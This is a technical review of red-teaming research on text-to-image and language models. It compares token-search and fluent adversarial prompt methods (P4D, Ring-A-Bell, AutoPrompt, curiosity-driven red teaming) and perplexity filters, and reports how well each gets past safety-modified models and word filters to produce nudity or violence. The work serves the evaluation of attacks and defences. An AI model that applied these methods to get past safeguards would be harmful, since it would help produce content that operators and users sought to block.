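The table doesn't support Komaei Koma and colleagues' conclusion that BEAP's prompts stay within the distribution of natural human-written text. If BEAP's prompts were distributed like the I2P prompts, the detector would flag about half of them, but it flags a quarter. Similar mean perplexities don't show that two sets of prompts are alike either, since a recipe and a legal notice could easily have the same perplexity.

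The human prompts probably did badly because so many are lists of keywords. *Linguistic Profiling of Deepfakes* (2024) found that some also use brackets to adjust the model's attention to a word, and that people using customized models often typed only tags. Users of DALL·E, Midjourney and the standard Stable Diffusion wrote longer text that was closer to ordinary sentences, so a detector's false alarms will depend on which service it is used with.

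*DACTYL* (2025) explains that language models tend to write predictable text, and that some detectors of machine-written text rely on this. A very low perplexity can therefore be a hint that no person typed the prompt. *DACTYL* also notes that unusual combinations of words raise perplexity. People often use such combinations in image prompts because they want pictures of unusual things, such as an avocado-shaped armchair.

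Komaei Koma and colleagues used the 200 I2P prompts most strongly associated with nudity, so the 51% figure is not an estimate for ordinary image prompts. People who want such images may write differently from everyone else. The figure does show that a detector can reject prompts written by people.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also found that prompts for language models can be fluent without being typical. They wanted prompts that make other language models produce extremely long answers. They took the search method of Eshra and colleagues, which turned random points into strings of unrelated tokens, and replaced the conversion step with a model that had learned to write text. Median character-level perplexity fell from about 38,000 to 3.6, compared with 1.9 for 735 prompts that people had written to a chat assistant. The new prompts still contained invented product names and broken-off sentences,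 and Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts read like generic text rather than typical requests.

Changing the wording also changed the risk estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce an extremely long answer with the gibberish prompts, but the two models were within a factor of 1.6 of each other with the more readable prompts. The estimated risk fell for five of the ten models tested and rose for two, so no simple correction would convert a failure rate on gibberish into one on readable text.

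### What would measure typicality

A more direct approach is to train a language model on prompts that people have typed, then measure the probability it assigns to a discovered prompt. *DiffusionDB* contains 1.8 million distinct prompts that could be used for training. A model trained on them would assign relatively high probability to "4k" and "unreal engine" after a comma. It would also reflect the habits of Stable Diffusion users in 2022, so someone testing a current chat-based tool would need that tool's own logs.

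The raw probability would still depend on length. A tester could set aside some logged prompts during training and compare each discovered prompt with those of about the same length. A prompt more surprising than 99% of them would be untypical, whatever its grammar. Picture captions are much easier to get than logs, but they would be a poor substitute, because Xie and colleagues found a clear gap between users' prompts and the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures used to train image models.

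The other option is to train a classifier to distinguish logged prompts from prompts proposed by the search, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, the search's prompts resemble the logged ones in every respect it can detect.

A classifier could also help with the importance weights that the accidental harm rate requires. Let $c(x)$ be the probability it gives that prompt $x$ came from the log. For a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds,

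$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{u(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is the required weight. This would avoid having to calculate $u(x)$ and $q(x)$ separately. If the classifier gives a prompt a 1% chance of coming from the log, its weight is about 0.01.

I would not expect this to be easy in practice, one might say, but the obstacles are specific.

The classifier must be trained on every prompt the search proposed, not just the successful ones, or it will estimate the wrong ratio. It may rely on trivial differences, such as a full stop at the end of every prompt from the search. Very small weights are also hard to estimate, because distinguishing a weight of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001 takes a great many examples. The log should exclude prompts from people who were seeking harmful images.

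No published study appears to have used either method on discovered image prompts. The closest is *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), which plotted the embeddings of prompts found by search and of plainly worded requests for sexual or violent images. The two groups separated clearly, which suggests that a classifier could tell them apart. But both groups were attempts to get harmful images, so the plot does not show how either compares with ordinary prompts.

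### What perplexity filters catch and what they block

Perplexity can also be used as a filter that rejects any prompt above a set score. The early tests were on language models. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 attack prompts found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-by-token search, along with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attack prompts. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, which leaves the model little context to predict from, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

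Alon and Kamfonas got better results from a classifier that also considered length, because the searched prompts were long and the strangest ordinary prompts were short. It caught 355 of 359 searched attacks in the test set, excluding ten that still had a meaningless placeholder in place of the searched text. It caught none of the 23 attacks that people had written. Length may help less with image generators, where ordinary prompts can be both long and full of disconnected keywords.

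Jain and colleagues set their limit at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in a standard collection. At most 1% of the prompts found by automated search got through. When it scored whole prompts, the filter also blocked 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, with rates from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the scoring model. When it scored ten-token chunks, the average was 8.9%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to block one ordinary request in ten, and suggest using high perplexity as a reason for further checks instead.

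They also tried adding low perplexity to the search's goal. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the chunk filter. With a larger weight, the attacks stopped working. This result reflects the limits of 2023 search methods and does not show that fluent attacks are necessarily weak.

Even a low false-alarm rate means many ordinary prompts are flagged on a large service. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a service's 100 million daily prompts is a gibberish attack, and that a filter flags every attack but also 1% of ordinary prompts. Each day it would flag 100,000 attacks and 999,000 ordinary prompts, so about ten out of every eleven flagged prompts would be ordinary.

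Perplexity filters can miss fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of readable attacks on language models. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, and 346 of the attacks succeeded. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) expects such filters to work only on text that people cannot understand, and warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

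Whether a filter catches prompts that fall between gibberish and good prose depends on where its operator sets the limit. Al-Lawati and colleagues chose limits that would wrongly flag 1% or 5% of the 735 human prompts. Both limits caught all the gibberish. The stricter 5% setting caught 94.2% of the more readable machine prompts, and the 1% setting caught 67.9%. These prompts read far better than random tokens but still stood out from the human ones.

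A filter can look better than it is if the ordinary prompts used to test it are all simple English questions, because almost any attack will stand out among them. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) therefore uses ordinary prompts with perplexity matched to that of the attacks for its main test. In a harder test, the ordinary prompts have higher perplexity than the attacks.

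For image models, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *AdvI2I*, measured how often five kinds of searched prompt produced sexual or violent images with and without a perplexity filter:

| Search | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | 68% | 16% |
| SneakyPrompt | 48% | 28% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98% | 6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 6% |
| MMA-Diffusion, explicit keywords removed | 64% | 34% |

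The filter eliminated nearly all successes of the two strongest attacks, which build their prompts from random tokens. SneakyPrompt, the weakest attack without a filter, kept more than half of its successes. The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on whether a filter is present. Ring-A-Bell's success rate is 50 percentage points higher than SneakyPrompt's without a filter but 22 points lower with one.

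These figures don't show how often the filter flags ordinary users' safe prompts. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) measured this for a different, more readable attack on image generators, using the same two perplexity limits that Alon and Kamfonas had tested, 400 and 1,000. At 400, the filter flagged safe DALL·E prompts at least as often as unsafe ones. At 1,000, it missed more than 80% of the unsafe prompts.

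## Experiments with unconstrained token search

Token searches produce some of the strangest discovered prompts, including Ring-A-Bell's strings. The nonsense is a side effect of the scoring, which is based on each prompt's text encoder embedding and doesn't reward grammar or meaning.

Researchers have studied unconstrained token search with harmless targets such as fish, turtles and birds. Most of their experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion and other models from 2022 and 2023, so the success rates do not apply to current services.

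### Why the search drifts into gibberish

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for short suffixes that make Stable Diffusion replace one object with another. To turn a fish into a turtle, their program starts with "a fish swimming in an aquarium", adds five tokens, and tries to maximize

$$S(x) = \cos\big(H(x_{\text{turtle}}), H(x)\big) - \cos\big(H(x_{\text{fish}}), H(x)\big).$$

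Here $x$ is the prompt with its suffix, $x_{\text{fish}}$ and $x_{\text{turtle}}$ are the plain sentences about each animal, and $H$ is the text encoder's output, written as one long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The score therefore rises as the prompt's encoding moves towards that of the turtle sentence and away from that of the fish sentence.

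Suppose a nonsense suffix gives similarities of 0.80 to the turtle sentence and 0.60 to the fish sentence, for a score of 0.20. A readable suffix gives 0.78 and 0.62, for a score of 0.16. The search keeps the nonsense suffix, even if the two pictures look equally good.

Nonsense suffixes also far outnumber readable ones. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ suffixes of five tokens. If a fluent writer had 100 sensible choices for each token, only 10 billion of these suffixes would be readable, or about one in 30 trillion. The best suffix is therefore very unlikely to be readable unless readability improves the score.

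With CLIP, readability may not strengthen an attack much. Earlier research cited by Shahgir and colleagues found that CLIP behaves rather like a bag of words, capturing which words are present but little of how they relate. Shahgir and colleagues therefore changed several tokens at once, which would quickly make a sentence unreadable. With this search, 26.4% of suffixes succeeded, slightly more than the 24.4% from a version that changed one token at a time.

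A search can produce gibberish even when the best possible answer is a readable sentence. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) encoded 100 picture captions and searched for text that would produce the same embeddings. The original captions would have had a similarity of 1, the maximum. With a standard CLIP encoder, the search reached an average similarity of 0.89 but recovered only 34.4% of the original words. The results scored 8.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap that takes word order into account. With a larger encoder, the similarity rose to 0.94 and the BLEU score fell to 5.6. Text can therefore have nearly the same embedding as a sentence without resembling it.

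### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

Gibberish prompts first attracted wide attention through a method that needed no access to a model's internals. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked DALL-E 2 for pictures containing writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The model drew garbled words. When Daras and Dimakis used these words as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the model had developed a hidden vocabulary.

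Their own tests showed that this vocabulary was unreliable. A phrase they translated as "bugs" produced bugs or pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird phrase was more robust, but it sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different artistic style. Combining the two phrases into a sentence meaning "birds eating bugs" worked for some images but not others. They acknowledged that finding reliable phrases took a lot of experimentation, so the published examples are the best of many attempts.

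The researcher Benjamin Hilton disputed the claim. He found that adding "3D render" to the bug phrase produced sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. His best guess was random chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looks like a Latin species name. Chance does not explain everything, though. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* notes that removing single characters from the gibberish words changed the images in very specific ways, but also that the words did not reliably combine as they would in a real language.

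Daras and Dimakis themselves offered a less exotic explanation, that CLIP's text encoder happens to place the bird phrase close to the word "bird". Token search is a deliberate way to find such phrases.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) showed that people can also construct such words on purpose. Macaronic prompting joins pieces of words from several languages, such as parts of the French "papillon", the Italian "farfalla" and the German "Schmetterling" to produce a butterfly. Evocative prompting uses an invented word that resembles a familiar type of word, such as a mock-Latin name that might suggest an animal. Both methods exploit the way the encoder splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, which can have associations even if the whole word means nothing. This could also explain the bird phrase without assuming a hidden vocabulary.

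### Turning a fish into a turtle

Shahgir and colleagues tested their suffixes on 100 pairs of sentences that differed by one noun. They ran the search ten times for each pair and generated five images with each suffix. They counted a suffix as successful if at least three of the five images matched the target sentence and not the original. To check the matches, they used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its answers agreed with the majority of three human raters on 86% of a sample of images.

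The suffixes worked 26.4% of the time, but success depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Turning the fish into a turtle worked 90% of the time, while turning the turtle into a fish worked 1.5% of the time (0% according to an appendix). A horse swimming in a lake became a swan in 90% of attempts, but the reverse never worked. Some pairs were more balanced, such as a man and a woman reading in a library, where changing the man to a woman worked 70% of the time and the reverse 50%. Swapping a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

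Across the 100 pairs, the difference in perplexity between target and original had almost no correlation with the success rate ($r = 0.05$). The researchers had expected prompts with high perplexity to be more vulnerable, and natural-sounding targets to be easier to reach than strange ones. Neither idea explains the aquarium pair, in which the search easily moved the picture from the fish sentence, with a perplexity of 93, to the less predictable turtle sentence, with a perplexity of 242.

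The perplexities are for the plain sentences, before the search adds a suffix, so the correlation does not show whether a readable suffix would work as well as gibberish.

Two other measurements did help predict success. One was how reliably the model drew the target when prompted for it directly, estimated from 64 images per sentence. This correlated weakly with success ($r = 0.28$). If Stable Diffusion rarely draws a dragon guarding treasure when prompted for one, adding a suffix is unlikely to make it do so.

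The better predictor was the model's default for the scene. They replaced the animal with a blank token, giving "a [blank] swimming in an aquarium", and measured how far each full sentence was from this blank version in the encoder's space:

$$\Delta = d(\text{target}, \text{blank}) - d(\text{original}, \text{blank}).$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the target is closer to the default than the original is. Their printed formula uses the symbol for cosine similarity, but their description and results only make sense if it stands for a distance. $\Delta$ had a correlation of $-0.39$ with success, so targets near the default were easier to reach. For the aquarium, the default was closer to a turtle than to a fish. They expected the opposite, since fish are the more obvious thing to find in an aquarium, and they leave explaining this to future work.

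Together, the two measurements separated easy swaps from hard ones. The table gives the average success rate for each combination:

| Model draws the target when asked | Target closer to the default | Original closer to the default |
|---|---|---|
| In at least 90% of images | 60% | 17% |
| Less often | 17% | 5% |

On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, which they generated automatically from picture captions, the rates ranged from 9% to 35%. They attribute the smaller gap to flaws in this set, where some pairs describe scenes that look alike.

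A search's success rate therefore depends heavily on the content the tester chooses. If one team tests gibberish prompts on easy swaps and another tests readable prompts on hard ones, the gibberish will look stronger even if the wording makes no difference. A fair comparison has to use the same originals and targets for both kinds of prompt.

### Gibberish that names its target

Many of these suffixes are more meaningful than they look. One that produced a turtle was "tortoise're dly applying", and one that turned a dog into a light bulb used the word "bulb" three times. Shahgir and colleagues found that their search tended to include the target's name in the suffix. When they prohibited the token for "castle", the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort" instead, or spelled out "castle" with smaller tokens. The attack was just as effective.

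A prompt can therefore be gibberish and still not look harmless. The suffix is nonsense, but a filter for the word "tortoise" would catch it. Such a prompt is also little evidence of hidden weaknesses, since it is more or less an ungrammatical request for a tortoise.

The search needed words like these to add something new to the picture. When restricted to single characters such as digits and punctuation marks, it could still remove things, such as the young man from "a snake and a young man", but it couldn't change a bee on a flower into a bee on a leaf. The researchers suspect that stray characters disturb the encoder's output without adding any information to it. Success rates for removing an object and for producing a particular one should therefore not be compared as if the tasks were equally hard.

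### What a readability requirement costs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, ran the same search with and without a requirement for fluent text. Their program keeps the name of the wanted object and changes other words until a classifier no longer recognizes the object in the picture. It tries to minimize

$$\ell_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{fluency}} + \gamma\,(1 - \text{BERTScore}).$$

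The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows something else. The fluency term penalizes words that a language model would not predict from the preceding text. BERTScore measures how similar the new prompt is in meaning to the original. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much each requirement counts.

A program can't make gradual adjustments to a choice between whole words. Du and colleagues therefore have it learn a probability for every word at each position, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, and then draw actual prompts from those probabilities. They tested it on long descriptions of 1,000 kinds of object:

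| Requirements | Success rate | Similarity to original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| Similar meaning | 89.8% | 0.51 |
| Fluency | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The fluency requirement reduced attack strength by about ten percentage points, and the similarity requirement reduced it only a little. This is good evidence that requiring natural wording weakens the attacks this kind of search finds, and that the loss can be modest.

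The absolute success rates are less informative. For each kind of object, the program drew 100 candidate prompts, made an image from each, and kept any whose image the classifier mislabelled. An attack appears to count as a success if at least one candidate worked, so the classifier had many chances to make a mistake. Even with the unedited long descriptions, CLIP classifiers failed to recognize the object in 19% to 30% of images. As a check, Du and colleagues counted an attack only if three classifiers all missed the object, and the success rates hardly changed. But all three also missed it in about 10% of images from unedited descriptions.

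For comparison, random edits succeeded on 41.4% of the long descriptions and on 79.2% of short prompts such as "a photo of a bat". The full search reached 91.1% on the short prompts, so random edits were enough for most of that success.

Du and colleagues also do not measure fluency directly. They report similarity figures from CLIP, but not perplexity or readers' ratings of how natural the prompts sound. A penalty for unlikely words reduces gibberish but does not eliminate it. Some of the printed prompts are readable, but one begins "A mean like hourglass consists of two renfrepanels".

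SAGE, the system introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), instead keeps prompts readable by choosing from words that a language model suggests. It starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" and has LLaMA suggest at least 100 possible next words. It then calculates which direction in the encoder's space would make the cat disappear, picks the suggested word closest to that direction, and repeats this for up to ten words.

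SAGE can also search without any language requirement by adjusting the numbers that represent one extra token. The result need not match any token in the vocabulary. This gives the search even more freedom than allowing gibberish does, but the result can't be typed as a prompt, so an attacker would need access to the model's internals to use it.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human raters confirmed success for 87.5% of the unrestricted searches and 59.8% of the readable ones. An unrestricted search had to find a token that failed in more than 80% of 100 images, while a readable prompt needed to fail in only 10%. The 28-point gap therefore understates the difference, because the readable search had a much easier target.

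Among the successful cases, the unrestricted tokens failed in 86.7% of images on average and the readable prompts in 67.5%. This comparison is also skewed, because tokens counted as successes only if they failed in at least 80% of images.

The readability requirement made strong prompts harder to find, but individual readable prompts could be just as strong. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but "a photo of a cat fighting fish" left out the cat in 97% of images. Other ordinary verbs could also cause failures. A prompt for a cat "tracking bears" left out the cat 96% of the time, and one for a cat "chasing dogs" failed in 66% of images, compared with 29% for a cat "playing with dogs".

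### When the edit changes the request

In some of these cases, the picture may be a reasonable response to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 interpreted "cat fighting fish" as a prompt about fighting fish, a real kind of fish. When Du and colleagues changed "a photo of a bat" to "a photo of a bat and a ball", the picture changed from the animal to a baseball bat. They count this as a successful attack, but many people who typed the new prompt would want that picture.

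Other examples are clearer failures. When Du and colleagues asked for a silver salmon and a feather, the model drew a feather in the shape of a salmon. When they changed a mountain's "peak" to "peafowl", the mountain vanished. They attribute this to the bird's outline forming earlier as the model removes the noise, which leaves no room for the mountain.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that an unconstrained edit can change what a caption asks for. They let a program change up to two characters in picture captions and gave the edited captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a text encoder they had trained to resist such changes. The program changed "bear" to "beer", "stop" to "shop" and "bananas" to "bandanas". The model drew what the edited captions described, but an automatic test that compared these images with the original captions would record failures. The researchers therefore call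 these attacks invalid. They give examples but do not report how often this happened.

Someone who types "beer" instead of "bear" by accident may get an unwanted picture, but the mistake is in the typing. Any change to the image model that fixed this would also spoil the picture for people who do want beer. A tester can identify such cases by comparing each image with the edited prompt as well as the original.

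Their remedy is to reject edits that introduce new English words. The program then produces misspellings such as "!rizzly bear" and "scop sign", which preserve the meaning but look less natural. The check still misses words that aren't in its dictionary, such as "smurf", which replaced "surf" in one caption. Fluency and validity can therefore conflict for very small edits, because replacing one real word with another keeps the prompt readable but changes the request, while an edit that preserves the request often leaves a visible error.

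### Language-model encoders and rewritten prompts

Daras and Dimakis wondered whether Imagen, which encodes prompts with a language model instead of CLIP, would also have a hidden vocabulary. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues provide related evidence from SAGE's tests on DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with the large language model T5-XXL. SAGE's unrestricted search succeeded in 84.2% of cases on DeepFloyd, close to the 87.5% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its readable search succeeded in 52.1% of cases on DeepFloyd and 59.8% on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

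DeepFloyd was much better than Stable Diffusion at capturing how the words in a prompt relate. Prompts that linked nouns and verbs, such as "a cat drawing a flower", failed in 26.5% of images on DeepFloyd and 90.4% on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion often produced a drawing of a cat and a flower instead. For prompts that linked nouns and adjectives, the failure rates were 31.4% and 91.5%. The rates were closer for prompts about specific actions, 50.1% and 66.3%. For some of these prompts, DeepFloyd drew all the right objects but distorted them, which suggests that the encoder encoded the prompt correctly but the image generator could not draw the scene.

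A better encoder depends more on grammar and word order, so it might also make gibberish less effective. SAGE does not test this, because its unrestricted search adjusts numbers directly and so does not show whether any string of real tokens would have the same effect on DeepFloyd.

Shahgir and colleagues did try strings of real tokens on a newer system, DALL·E 3, but none of their suffixes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 worked. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) describes how DALL·E 3 uses a language model to expand prompts before generating an image, so a meaningless suffix might not reach the image generator intact. But rewriting may not explain the failure, because the suffixes also failed to transfer between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, which use different text encoders and do not rewrite prompts.

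Du and colleagues had more success with readable prompts. They took several from Stable Diffusion and showed examples that also worked on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, including "a photo of a howler monkey and a snake". They do not give a success rate, and both systems are older than DALL·E 3. Still, ordinary words plausibly transfer better, since every encoder has to learn what "snake" means, while a nonsense string may depend on the quirks of one encoder.

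Reusing old suffixes is a weak test of a system that rewrites prompts. A stronger test would run a new search against the whole system and score each candidate on the image generated after rewriting. This search might well favour readable text, because a rewriter can discard nonsense but has to preserve whatever it interprets as the user's request.

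## Experiments that reward or require fluent prompts

To make a search produce readable prompts, researchers mainly either subtract a penalty for strange text from each prompt's score or have a language model write the text. Several systems built in these ways have more reported successes than token searches. They also differ from token searches in other ways that could explain the results, so it is unclear from these comparisons whether natural wording weakens attacks.

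### The fluency penalty

Let $S(x)$ be the search's estimate of a prompt's strength, and let $D(x)$ measure how strange its text is, for example by the logarithm of its perplexity. A search with a fluency penalty tries to maximize

$$S(x) - \lambda D(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much strangeness costs. At $\lambda = 0$ the search ignores wording altogether.

Imagine a search for prompts that put a bicycle in the picture, with three candidates:

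| Candidate | Strength | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.90 | 8 |
| Awkward phrase | 0.80 | 5 |
| Ordinary sentence | 0.70 | 4 |

The search picks the gibberish if $\lambda$ is below 0.033, the awkward phrase if it is between 0.033 and 0.1, and the ordinary sentence if it is higher. Each change of prompt as $\lambda$ rises makes the result more readable but weaker. If the ordinary sentence also had a strength of 0.90, the search would pick it at any positive $\lambda$, without losing strength. So if there is a trade-off, strength should fall as $\lambda$ rises.

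A perfect search can never gain strength from a larger penalty. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the best prompts at weights $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Since each is the best at its own weight,

$$S(x_1) - \lambda_1 D(x_1) \ge S(x_2) - \lambda_1 D(x_2),$$
$$S(x_2) - \lambda_2 D(x_2) \ge S(x_1) - \lambda_2 D(x_1).$$

Adding the two lines gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(D(x_1)-D(x_2)) \ge 0$, so $x_2$ is no stranger than $x_1$. The first line then implies that $S(x_1) \ge S(x_2)$. If a penalty increases success in an experiment, and the result isn't due to chance, then either the search without the penalty missed better prompts or $S$ is a poor measure of what the researchers count as success.

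*ADAPT* (2026) suggests how a search might miss them. The paper studies a different task, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. One of its hypotheses is that a fluency penalty smooths over narrow valleys in the search landscape, where a token search could get stuck.

A search can also reach low perplexity without producing readable text. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, added a perplexity penalty to a token search on language models. The search often repeated one token dozens of times, which lowers perplexity because language models assign a high probability to a word that has just occurred several times in a row. It also produced text that had low perplexity under the scoring model but that people would consider nonsense. Thompson and Sklar responded by averaging perplexity over several models and penalizing repetition. A token that occurs $n$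 times adds $(n-1)^{1.5}$ units to the penalty, so two occurrences add 1 and five add 8. They acknowledge that this is too harsh on words like "the".

When a language model writes the text, the search considers mostly readable prompts whatever the value of $\lambda$. Switching off the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero doesn't bring back the gibberish, so an experiment that does this compares readable prompts with slightly less readable ones.

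### AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt uses both methods. It cuts a human-written prompt to at most 50 tokens and has the language model Llama-3.1-8B add up to 15 more. At each step it tries several next tokens, generates an image from each version, and scores how well the image matches examples and descriptions of the unwanted content. The score includes a perplexity penalty, and AutoPrompt also steers the language model away from a list of explicit words. It then trains the language model on the best endings, so the model can write endings for new prompts without a search.

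Liu and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on four versions of Stable Diffusion with different safety modifications, called ESD, SLD-MAX, Receler and AdvUnlearn. The starting prompts came from I2P, and none had produced a harmful image from the modified model on its own. A new prompt apparently counted as a success if a classifier flagged at least one of three images, although the printed definition has this the wrong way round. The table compares AutoPrompt with P4D, the strongest of the three token searches in the test:

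| Content and model | AutoPrompt | AutoPrompt without its fixed phrase | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 61.5% | 17.0% | 41.5% |
| Nudity, SLD-MAX | 70.5% | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Nudity, Receler | 36.5% | 15.5% | 41.5% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 30.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Violence, ESD | 73.8% | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Violence, SLD-MAX | 20.7% | 16.5% | 31.0% |
| Violence, Receler | 44.0% | 30.2% | 67.2% |
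| Violence, AdvUnlearn | 66.0% | 30.9% | 60.8% |

AutoPrompt won five of the eight comparisons. P4D's biggest win was on violence with Receler, where it succeeded on 78 of 116 starting prompts and AutoPrompt on 51. Two of AutoPrompt's wins, on violence with ESD and AdvUnlearn, were by only five prompts each. P4D was also much slower, averaging 76.5 hours in the nudity tests, compared with 13.5 hours to train AutoPrompt and 41 seconds to run it.

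The middle column shows how much AutoPrompt depends on a hint. Liu and colleagues insert a short fixed phrase that they chose for each kind of content between the human prompt and the language model's ending. In the bicycle example, it might be "and a cyclist with". Without the phrase, AutoPrompt did worse than P4D in all eight comparisons. The phrase alone, without any search, succeeded 19.5% of the time on nudity with AdvUnlearn, twice as often as P4D. Readable text can therefore beat gibberish, but people supplied this text, and the token searches apparently had no such hint.

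#### How readable the prompts are

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with Qwen2.5-7B, a different language model from the one that guided the search. This makes it less likely that the low scores depend on one model's quirks. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the variances they report:

| Search | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 167 | 110 |
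| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2,776 | 11,700 |
| P4D | 4,599 | 8,000 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 11,646 | 9,800 |

UnlearnDiffAtk's standard deviation is four times its mean, so a few extreme prompts must account for much of the total. If 95.4% of its prompts scored 200 and the other 4.6% scored 56,000, the mean and standard deviation would roughly match those in the table. The typical UnlearnDiffAtk prompt would then be almost as predictable as AutoPrompt's. Medians would show whether this is so, but the paper gives only means and variances.

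AutoPrompt's mean perplexity also partly reflects how people write, since up to 50 of a prompt's 65 tokens are human text, which dilutes any strangeness in the ending. Despite the low perplexity, some of the printed endings look like fragments of stock-photo captions, and several stop mid-sentence.

#### The effect of the word filter

Liu and colleagues required prompts from every method to contain none of the words on their list of explicit terms, which has 23 entries for nudity and 17 for violence. AutoPrompt's search was built to avoid these words, while the token searches often used them.

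In one experiment without AutoPrompt's own word ban, the filter blocked 87% of AutoPrompt's prompts, and the success rate fell from 61.5% to 9.5%. The figures match the ESD nudity test, which had 200 prompts. If they come from that test, 26 prompts passed the filter and 19 of those (73%) worked, compared with 63% of the prompts that passed with the ban on. The prompts that passed without the ban were therefore no weaker against the image model. The filter may have hidden the strength of the token searches in the same way, especially Ring-A-Bell, whose success rate never exceeded 2.5% in this comparison.

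#### Switching off the penalty

Liu and colleagues also tested AutoPrompt without the perplexity penalty. Mean perplexity rose only from 167 to 198, which suggests that most of the readability came from the language model that wrote the endings. The success rate fell from 61.5% to 35%, though it should have risen if naturalness came at the expense of attack strength.

A perfect search could not have benefited from the penalty, so something else must explain the drop. The search may have got stuck more often without the penalty, as *ADAPT*'s hypothesis would suggest. The language model may also learn predictable endings more easily when it trains on them. Or the image-matching score may have been higher for pictures that resembled the target without counting as harmful. The gap is too large to result from the choice of 200 test prompts, but the paper reports only one figure for each version,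 and results might vary widely between training runs.

Another result from the same experiments looks more like a trade-off between fluency and success. When Liu and colleagues stopped comparing images with descriptions of the unwanted content, the fluency penalty made up more of the remaining score. Perplexity fell to 67 and success to 30.5%. But the search also had less information about its target, which alone could explain the lower success rate.

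Liu and colleagues say that their emphasis on low perplexity and on getting past filters may occasionally weaken the attack. Their example is a word ban so strict that it excludes words the attack needs. In that case, the attack is weaker because the prompts must look harmless rather than because they must be fluent.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to write test prompts. It earned rewards for provoking harmful responses and for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. To keep the text natural, they subtracted

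$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model writes prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the original, untrained version would write it. The penalty grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the original would rarely produce.

For tests on instruction-following models, Hong and colleagues also subtracted the probability of gibberish according to madhurjindal's detector. They found this penalty easy to satisfy, but some successful prompts still rambled, including one that begins "Spain's best men in the world in a 10 year period". *GenBreak* (2025), a system for image models, uses the same kind of penalty and a separate one for misused symbols.

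Some of these successes were harmless. One prompt that succeeded against the chat version of Llama 2 was "How do I find out if my cat is a good friend of mine?" The model politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier rated this reply 99% likely to be toxic. A search limited to natural prompts can still exploit its classifier's mistakes, so a readable prompt with a high score may not be an attack.

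Hong and colleagues varied $\beta$ when GPT-2 continued film reviews. Higher values led to fewer toxic responses and more varied prompts. They suggest that a model held close to its original version stays bad at red-teaming if the original was bad at it. The result is consistent with a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength, but the penalty applies to more than poor grammar. If the original model seldom writes about bicycles, training it to write fluent sentences about them also incurs the penalty.

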